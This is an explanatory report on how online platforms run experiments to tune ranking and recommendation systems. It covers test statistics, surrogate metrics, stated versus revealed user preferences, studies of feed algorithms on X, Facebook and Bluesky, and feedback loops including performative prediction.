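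Engineers also find it hard to reward distant results. Ie and colleagues note that very long horizons, such as a customer's lifetime, cause problems for any reinforcement learning method. Whether someone still uses a video site next year depends on thousands of recommendations, as well as on new jobs, new babies and rival apps, so the effect of one recommendation is almost impossible to isolate. Engineers can measure how long the person watched a recommended video within minutes.

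## How is it decided that a change is an improvement?

Companies usually decide whether to keep a new reward or scoring formula by running a live experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. It estimates that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year.

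This practice is the basis for an argument about what ranking systems optimise. A company that keeps only the changes that raise some metric M, like the invented video site, will gradually tune its system to M, even if nobody trained a model on it. Apple growers can breed sweeter apples in the same way, by planting seeds from the sweetest ones, without knowing which genes matter. The gain from each change can be tiny, but 200 changes a year that each raise M by 0.05% together raise it by 10.5% (1.0005²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.105).

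On this view, a system in practice optimises the metric used to decide which changes to launch, whatever its training loss or scoring formula contains. *Measuring Metrics* (2016), on Microsoft's search engine Bing, confirms that organisations use metrics to choose which features to release and to set goals for teams. But the argument holds only if tests can tell good changes from bad ones and companies act on the results.

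### From random assignment to a decision

When a user opens the site, software converts their account number or browser cookie into an effectively random number. It uses this number to assign the user to group A, which gets the existing system, or group B, which gets the changed one. The user stays in the same group on later visits. Because only chance determines the assignment, the groups are alike on average in age, habits and everything else. If they behave differently, the cause is either the change or luck.

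The software logs what both groups do. Analysts then calculate the metric for each user, such as the number of days they visited, and compare the groups' averages. If group A averages 4.00 days and group B 4.02, the change appears to raise visits by 0.5%. The analysts work out how often luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction. If it would do so less than 5% of the time, they call the difference statistically significant. The company normally releases a change that brings a significant gain and no serious harm elsewhere.

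The comparison assumes that the groups don't affect each other. This is hard to guarantee on a social network, where a user in group B may reply to a friend in group A. Engineers also check the test software itself by running A/A tests, in which both groups get the same system. About 5% of these should show a significant difference, and a much higher share points to a fault.

Companies rely on tests partly because their staff are bad at predicting the results. *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, describes how a Bing employee suggested longer ad headlines in 2012. Nobody expected much from the idea, so it waited for more than six months. A few hours into the test, suspiciously high revenue set off an alarm. The increase turned out to be real, at 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the US alone. But only a third of the ideas tested at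 Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and the success rate at Bing and Google was about 10–20% for some measures.

### How many users a test needs

The number of users needed depends on how much users differ on the metric, measured by its standard deviation σ, and on the smallest difference the company wants to detect, δ. The average of n users has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. The square root of 2σ²/n is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance produces.

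A result is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark four times out of five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × 2σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ² users per group

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 times the average, which is plausible when a few people use a site heavily and many hardly use it. Detecting a 0.5% change then takes 16 × 1.5² ÷ 0.005² = 1.44 million users per group. Detecting a change a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many users, or 144 million per group.

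Analysts can reduce the number of users a test needs by removing differences between users that existed before it began. Someone who visited every day last month will probably do so again this month, whichever group they are in. The analysts therefore predict each user's result from earlier behaviour and compare the groups on the difference between the actual and predicted results. If the correlation between earlier and later behaviour is ρ, the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²)σ². With a correlation of 0.7, that is 51% of the original, so a test that needed 1.44 million users per group now needs about 0.73 million, and one that needed 144 million needs about 73 million.

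YouTube is large enough to detect very small effects. Wang and colleagues report a change that raised a site-wide metric by 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. A site with ten million users could put five million in each group and, with the same spread in the metric and no variance reduction, would reliably detect only effects of about 0.27% or more. Testing for longer doesn't always help. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) found in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics did not shrink as a test went on.

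### Gains that are only luck

If a company tests 1,000 useless changes at the 5% significance level, about 50 will show a statistically significant difference. About 25 of these will look like losses and 25 like gains, and the company will launch the apparent gains.

In practice some changes do work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raise the metric and the other 900 do nothing. Tests that detect four out of five real gains will find 80 of them, but will also mistake about 22 of the useless changes for gains. More than a fifth of the launches would then be worthless.

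Testing also exaggerates real gains. Suppose a change truly raises M by 0.05% and the standard error is also 0.05%. The estimate is significant only if it exceeds 0.098%, so whenever this change passes the test, its measured gain is at least 1.96 times the true one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes correcting such estimates with information about which effects are plausible, because repeating the tests on a large scale would cost too much.

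Noise weakens the argument less than these numbers might suggest. With the same standard error, a change that truly lowers M by 0.05% would look like a significant gain only about once in 650 tests. Most changes that pass by luck therefore have no effect on M, so noise slows the rise in M but rarely reverses it. A change with no effect on M may still have other effects, such as favouring shriller headlines, that a test of M alone will not reveal.

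A company can measure the combined effect of all its launches by keeping some users out of the experiments. Bing did this with 10% of eligible users and changed the group once a year, according to Dmitriev (2016). *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) describes a similar group at Facebook.

### Several metrics, guardrails and vetoes

Most companies look at more than one metric, which makes it more likely that at least one will improve by chance. If a change has no effect on any of 20 independent metrics, the chance that at least one will show a significant gain is still 40%. A team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can therefore often claim success. The usual protection is to agree on one measure in advance, which may be a weighted combination. Bing's combination includes both revenue and signs of a good user experience, so someone has to decide how to weigh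 one against the other.

Guardrails restrict more directly which changes are launched. Bing (2013) tested extra links inside ads, which raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement, probably because the ads took up more space. Without the guardrail, Bing would probably have launched this version. Instead, engineers reduced the average number of ads per query, and the new version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net effect on users.

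But guardrails often fail to detect small harms. Buscher (2022), in *Running IR Experiments with Real Users*, gives the example of three changes that each raise the click rate with no visible effect on daily use, but together may reduce daily use. Suppose a site's tests can detect a fall in daily visits only if it is 0.3% or more, and each change reduces visits by 0.1%. Every change passes, and after ten launches the site has lost about 1% of its visits. Tests are more likely to detect a small gain in the launch metric, which is usually chosen to be sensitive, than a small loss in the guardrail, which may be a slower-moving but more important measure.

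People can also overrule the metric. Participants in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues agreed that estimated effects are only one input to launch decisions. Companies may reject a change because it would be expensive to maintain, or keep one for reasons unrelated to users. Wang and colleagues list seven changes for one part of YouTube. Only four significantly raised the site-wide metric, and two of the other three made training faster. Google's engineers also consider raters' scores before a launch.

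Metric results can also override people's opinions. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* credits Bing's tests with stopping many harmful features that important people in the company had been excited about.

A weaker form of the argument holds. Adjusting a system in this way raises M within the guardrails, but only as fast as tests can detect improvements, and only through changes that someone thought to test. This fairly accurately describes the hundreds of small adjustments that no executive looks at, but not decisions to replace M, such as YouTube's switch from views to watch time.

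### Bing: worse results, better numbers

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor search results, yet queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives wanted to increase Bing's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement by the measures closest to those goals.

Kohavi and colleagues explain that users had to search again when the first results were useless, and that they clicked more ads because the ads had become relatively more relevant. To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries a month into three factors:

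queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't serve as a launch metric because the test's design fixes it. Queries per session should usually fall, provided people find what they need. The remaining candidate is sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

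Suppose someone normally has 8 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 16 queries in total. Bad results push the average to 2.2 queries per session, and the total rises to 17.6. If the person later loses patience and comes back for only 6 sessions a month, the total falls to 13.2. A short test would record only the rise. Bing later deliberately made its results worse to study this, and Sigerson and colleagues quote the finding that users worked harder to complete their tasks but gradually came back less often.

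Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of Bing's launch metric and advised against judging search or ad experiments by revenue alone. The metric still relies on the assumption that people return because they are satisfied. That is reasonable for a search engine with a strong rival, but people also return out of habit or because of default settings.

### Google: more ads, fewer clicks

Google found a similar problem in its own advertising. Users who see many poor ads learn to ignore them, which Google calls ads blindness, and users who see good ones become more willing to click. A two-week test captures little of this. In an invented example, extra ads raise total clicks by 20% at first, but after some months users click 25% less than they otherwise would. Clicks end up at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 of the original level, so a change that first looked like a gain reduces clicks by 10%.

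Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured the learning separately from the immediate effect. One group saw a changed set of ads for months while another saw the usual ones. The researchers then showed both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the groups had experienced before.

This design gives a result only at the end, so they added a second group that also got the changed ads but had new members each day. Both groups saw the same kind of ads on a given day, but only the first had months of experience with them, so the difference between the groups showed how much users had learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

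Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that users learned from the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked, including both the ad's relevance and the page it led to. From these studies, the team built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, and used it to define a new metric for deciding which changes to launch. Google also changed its ad auction in 2011 to put more weight on users' satisfaction after a click. Over two years, it cut the number of ads on mobile search by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

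Google was still pursuing revenue, but the experiments led it to consider a longer period. Users benefited because ads that were bad for them also reduced Google's long-term income. By the same method, a change that annoyed users would count as an improvement if it raised long-term revenue.

### When early and late effects disagree

Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases in which a test run for the usual time would have led to the wrong decision. Three of them come from feeds and video:

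| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | After a year, time spent is higher than in the control group |
| Facebook drops some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a group of users | After a month, activity is higher by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts shown | After two years, activity is lower |
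| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the comparison group |

If Facebook had judged the notification change by time spent in the first weeks, it would have rejected a change that later scored better on the company's own metric. This is probably because people start to ignore notifications, or switch them off, when most of them are useless.

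Most workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and that publications exaggerate them because they are interesting. Some evidence supports this. A study of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft looked for a test in which a significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other, and found none.

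These figures are less reassuring than they look. Two months is short compared with the year or two Facebook's effects took to appear. Companies also stop tests early when results are obviously bad, so long-running tests are not typical. The known reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. A company that tests for two weeks may therefore judge most changes correctly but still be wrong about clickbait.

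Short tests also miss many infrequent visitors. Someone who visits once a month will often not appear in a seven-day test, while a daily user almost certainly will. Infrequent visitors therefore have the least influence on launch decisions, even though they are the most likely to give up on the site.

### Predicting late results from early ones

According to *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work* (2026), the outcomes companies care about, such as retention, may take 30, 60 or 90 days to appear, but companies have to decide sooner. They can instead use a surrogate metric, an early measure that predicts a later one. In the simplest kind, a company uses a change's effect on visits in the first week as its estimate of the effect six months later. In a surrogate index, a model combines several early measures into one prediction.

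Suppose past records show that for each extra day a user visits in their first week, their chance of still being active two months later is 5 percentage points higher. If a change adds 0.2 days, the index predicts a gain of 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point. This prediction is right only if the extra days cause people to stay. The link could instead arise because people with more free time both visit more and stay longer. *Introduction and Motivation* gives an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who see more crashes are less likely to cancel. Heavy users see more crashes and are also more likely to stay, so a model based only on crashes would predict that causing more of them reduces cancellations.

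A surrogate needs more than a causal link to the late outcome. As *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* (2026) states, the whole effect of the change on that outcome must pass through the surrogate. If a change adds visits in the first week but also makes people distrust the site, the index includes the extra visits but not the effect of the distrust.

A surrogate can also stop working once people aim for it. A participant in the workshop described how a team might notice that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before. Sigerson and colleagues add that an index learned from notification tests can give badly wrong results for ranking tests.

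The participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, in which random assignment rules out explanations like free time. But if group B happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both be high, even when the change did nothing. Across many tests with small effects, these chance differences make a useless surrogate look good. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and check whether the early results in one half predict the late results in the other.

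In practice, many companies use simple measures. The participants found that elaborate indices often did little better than the first week's effect on the metric they cared about, and that managers distrust numbers nobody can explain. Two organisations that compared surrogates with long-term results found that even biased surrogates can lead to mostly correct decisions, although companies often have too few long tests to detect failures.

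Netflix has a related problem: it can see whether members stayed by the end of a test, but most changes to recommendations affect this too little to measure. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes combining the two kinds of evidence:

decision score = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The proxy's weight, a, falls as the test gets larger and rises with the quality of the proxy. With the numbers from one of Chou's simulations, the formula gives the proxy a weight of about 93% with 1,000 users per group and 11% with 20,000. Typical effects on the proxy are ten times as large as those on the north star in this simulation, so even at 11% the proxy has about as much influence as the north star. A company may call retention its goal and still make most of its everyday decisions largely on engagement.

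Long experiments are the only real check on any of these methods. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single change for three months or more. But a company that learns an index from experiments alone needs at least as many long tests as the index has components, and many companies don't have enough.

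## Do users get what they say they want?

A live test shows what people do when a ranking changes, and companies usually treat this as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and those that people report when asked "stated preferences".

There is a good case for trusting behaviour. Watching a video takes time, while answering a survey question takes almost none, and people may claim to want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting prank clips. Users can also leave if they dislike what they get, yet ranking by predicted engagement makes them stay. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia for their review, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Several platforms told them that users kept on a roughly chronological feed for months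 or years spent much less time on the site and were less likely to keep coming back. At Twitter, such users saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The opposing view is that behaviour also reflects impulse, habit and provocation. Someone may watch ten more clips because the next one starts by itself, or answer a post because it made them furious. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A system that learns from such behaviour may give people more of what they can't resist, even when they would choose something else.

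Most people who hold either view allow exceptions. They disagree about how often users' behaviour differs from what users say they want, and about which should count when it does.

### When longer visits are worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted a refill.

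The model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. System 2 is deliberate and wants a limited number of items. After each one, it still wants another with probability q. When system 1 doesn't react, system 2 decides, and the user leaves if system 2 has had enough. Each item that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and any further items are worth nothing. For every item, the model also subtracts W, the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.

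On average, system 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items. The user then stays for as long as system 1 keeps reacting, which adds another p/(1 − p). It follows that

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = v/(1 − q) − W × session length

Here are four invented feeds with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
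| Original | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile | 0.95 | 0.50 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |

An engineer who sees only session length would count both the second and the third feed as big improvements on the original, although the second doubles the original's value to the user and the third removes most of that value. The model's main result is that longer sessions make users better off when they come from content that users want more of on reflection (their system 2 preference), and worse off when they come from content that is merely harder to stop consuming.

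System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it can foresee how the session will go, so the user stays away from the fourth feed entirely. A company that gradually made its feed harder to stop would see sessions grow from 11 items to 19 and beyond, and then lose the user without warning. Return visits are a better measure than session length, but they are not a complete safeguard, because the user in this example keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 9 to 1.

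The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. However, the model counts only system 2's preferences as the user's real ones, and someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is well spent may reject that. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against assuming that all online content is like potato chips, and only measurement can settle how much of it is.

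### Asking people about their own feeds

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about the tweets in their own feeds. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

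The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small difference and 0.5 as a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
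| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

These results give some support to both views of behaviour. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter had selected, so predicted engagement was a somewhat useful guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, but those tests could not reveal this preference.

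The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. People who get the political posts they ask for may therefore see fewer opposing views.

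Each tweet could score only 1, 0 or −1, so many must have tied. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, attacks on the other side became much rarer, and people did not see more from their own side.

Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have stayed on Twitter with it. That feed was also picked from only twenty tweets, whereas Twitter could have searched far more for polite posts from the other side. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Even the chronological feed was not purely their own choice, since people often follow accounts that a ranking system has shown them.

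Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, compared people's feeds with their general values. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 values, including humility, tolerance and hedonism, and used software to estimate which values the posts in their feeds expressed. According to 404 Media, posts from accounts people followed matched their values. But among the posts available, X's ranking was more likely to promote those that clashed with users' values.

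The researchers think the mismatch arises because people tend to like posts they agree with and reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's ranking seemed to give far more weight to a reply than to a like, which fits the weights X published in 2023. In an article reprinted by the technology site Stuff, the researchers add that the ranking favoured posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society safe over posts about caring for people or protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to, although Epstein told 404 Media that a larger supply of right-wing posts might also contribute.

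The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. A direct test would require changing the weight of replies for randomly chosen users. X changed how it treats replies in July 2026, which may have reduced the problem. A post that clashes with a user's values also isn't always unwelcome. A pacifist may want to read what generals think, and Epstein himself suspects that many people care about seeing a range of views.

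### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Surveys about single posts don't show how people respond to using a different feed for weeks. In an experiment published in 2023, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a roughly chronological feed during the 2020 US election. Over three months, the time these users spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation.

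The chronological feed also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Meta's usual ranking uses quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so switching it off removes both. On Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. A chronological feed is therefore a useful comparison, but not necessarily what people want.

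Critics objected that Meta had taken special measures against misinformation around the election, during the experiment. If so, the control group saw a more carefully ranked feed than usual, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how Meta's ordinary ranking affects content and attitudes. The objection gives little reason to doubt that people used the chronological feed less. The problem is hard to avoid because platforms can change their ranking during any study without telling the researchers.

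Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

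The table shows the results for the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed.

| After about seven weeks | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
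| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm on also made people more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. It did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other one. Among the 3,759 people who had started with the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on political opinions. This group was three times as large as the group that had started without it, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a significant effect.

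Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and far fewer posts from news organisations. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes, since Meta's users had already been using the algorithm before that experiment began.

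The explanation is plausible but not certain. People had chosen their original feeds, so those who started with the chronological feed may have reacted differently for other reasons. Compliance was mostly self-reported, and the study covered only active users in one country. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promoted whatever drew engagement, which at that time happened to be conservative content. The same ranking might promote left-wing content elsewhere.

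The experiment also complicates the argument that behaviour reveals preferences. Following an account is one of the more deliberate things people do on X, yet the ranking influenced whom they chose to follow. People also used X more with the algorithm switched on, but their reported well-being didn't significantly change.

### Ranking by quality, surveys or values

If engagement is an imperfect guide, companies can add other measures to the formula, such as a quality score. This score comes from human raters, a model trained on their ratings, or fixed rules. Many participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts users called "bad for the world" were more common than average among the most widely seen posts.

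Favouring quality often reduces use at first, but most participants believed that ranking by many kinds of quality score makes people more likely to stay over longer periods. The long tests of clickbait at Facebook and "trashy" videos at YouTube, described earlier, support this.

Surveys about single posts measure users' wishes more directly. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them. Like YouTube, other companies have to predict most of the answers, and one platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. They are poor guides to what one person thinks of one post, but small improvements can add up over thousands of posts. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that surveys can help a platform keep more users than engagement ranking does.

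The benefits to users are harder to establish. Changes to ranking can affect how often people report specific experiences, such as harassment, but the effects on general satisfaction or well-being are usually too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. This could mean that the benefits are small, or that one feed is only a small part of a person's life.

Users could also set the objective themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that lets people weight each of a set of basic values, then ranks posts by how strongly they express those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants created feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds. People can therefore use such controls when researchers ask them to, but few use the controls that real platforms already offer. Epstein has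 warned that ranking by values could create echo chambers.

One score per post may not be enough to express what people want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who were asked to arrange news feeds clearly distinguished between posts that would attract attention and posts that deserved priority. They also judged the feed as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. Someone may welcome one post about a war but not want twenty, even if each would get a good rating on its own.

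### Ranking for approval across political divides

Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience were of much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Twitter used the same principle to choose among the notes users write to correct misleading tweets.

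Researchers can test such rankings without a company's help by using a browser extension that rearranges the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 Americans on X during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, 2024). A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. The extension then moved flagged posts far down for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group.

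After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. While reading, the first group also felt about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on 100-point scales. The effects on emotions didn't last beyond the experiment. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have answered just to please the researchers.

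The change had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group. That difference could be due to chance, but a company would want a larger test before accepting it.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a larger and longer experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025.

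| Ranking | What it changed | Notable effects |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up | No significant effect on polarisation |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and moral outrage down | Polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes | Users reported worse experiences |
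| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Less time on X |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | Polarisation fell by 0.044, but users reported worse experiences |

Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States, that gap has grown by about the same amount every two and a half years on average. With ten main outcomes, at least one could easily have looked significant by chance. But the result is more convincing because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and because Piccardi and colleagues found something similar.

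Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The rise suggests that X's ranking was not maximising time spent, since outsiders were able to increase it while also reducing hostility. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and the result might differ on phones, where most people use social media.

People's reports of their own experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on average, and their well-being did not improve. Less hostility between parties may be good for a country, but it isn't necessarily what each user wants from a feed. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that some of the rankings may have replaced posts users valued.

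An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, had a more encouraging result. According to Northwestern University (2026), researchers assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks. A chronological feed and one designed to diversify what people saw both showed users less contentious content than an engagement-based feed, and users had a positive experience with them. But participants had to log in twice a day, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would otherwise have stopped using the network.

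In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's reported experience. It didn't add or remove any posts, so people still got the posts the platform had selected for them, but in a different order.

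## Does the feedback loop change users and content?

Most of the data used to train a ranking system record how people responded to what it had already shown them. When a company retrains the system on those responses, it learns partly from its own earlier choices, which can preserve mistakes about users and content. Retraining may also change the users and content themselves, but this effect is harder to measure and more disputed.

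### How an early guess locks in

Suppose videos A and B are equally good, and half of the viewers shown either one will click it. The system shows each video ten times, and by luck A gets six clicks and B gets four. If the system then always shows the video with the higher click rate, it shows only A. As more people see A, its measured rate settles near the true value of 0.5. B's rate stays at 0.4 because nobody sees B any more. Since 0.5 is higher than 0.4, the system keeps showing only A, even though B is just as good.

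A could still lose its lead by bad luck. If the next six viewers all ignored it, its rate would fall to 6/16, or 0.375, and B would get another chance. But A's rate has only about a 15% chance of ever dropping below 0.4. In the other 85% of cases, more data won't correct the error, because all the new data are about A.

Viewers lose nothing in this example, although B's maker loses an audience. If B is the better video, viewers lose too. Even if 60% of viewers would click B, it has a one-in-six chance of getting four or fewer clicks in its first ten showings, and the system could then keep showing A instead. The exploration described earlier solves this by occasionally showing B anyway. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender seems to have had a milder form of the problem before its training corrected for what older recommenders had shown.

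### When a prediction changes what it predicts

In this example, the viewers' tastes are fixed and only the system's estimate of them is wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed loops in which a model also changes the behaviour it predicts, and called such predictions performative. In one of their examples, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In another, recommendations shape people's preferences.

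Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed set of data. In a performative setting, each model θ produces its own data, D(θ), so the quantity to minimise is

performative risk(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

The process can settle at a stable model or an optimal one. A model is stable if no other model would make smaller errors on the data that this model produces. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it would itself produce.

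An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. A site predicts that a football fan will click a match video with probability q, and features such videos more prominently the higher q is. This increases the fan's interest, so the real chance of a click is

p = 0.7 + 0.2 × (q − 0.5)

If the site starts with q = 0.5, fans click 70% of the time. It retrains and predicts 0.7, so fans click 74% of the time. The next round gives 74.8%, and the click rate approaches 75%, the stable point where prediction and behaviour agree. The average squared error there is 0.1875.

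The optimal point is at q = 0.833. Fans then click 76.7% of the time, so the prediction is almost seven points too high. Yet the average squared error is only 0.1833, because people who nearly always click are easier to predict. Retraining would move the site away from this point, because the logs would show a 76.7% click rate and the next model would lower its prediction to match. Each round of retraining fits the existing logs without accounting for the different logs the new model will produce, so it can at best reach the stable point.

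It may not reach even that. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the error function curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the function's slope can change. If the data react too strongly, retraining can cycle without settling. In an extreme case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app would have this problem if every driver avoided the roads it predicted would be busy.

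The stable and optimal points are close together when the influence is weak and the error function is well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that the two points can otherwise be far apart, and they developed methods that look for the optimal point directly. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), stability and optimality don't imply each other in general.

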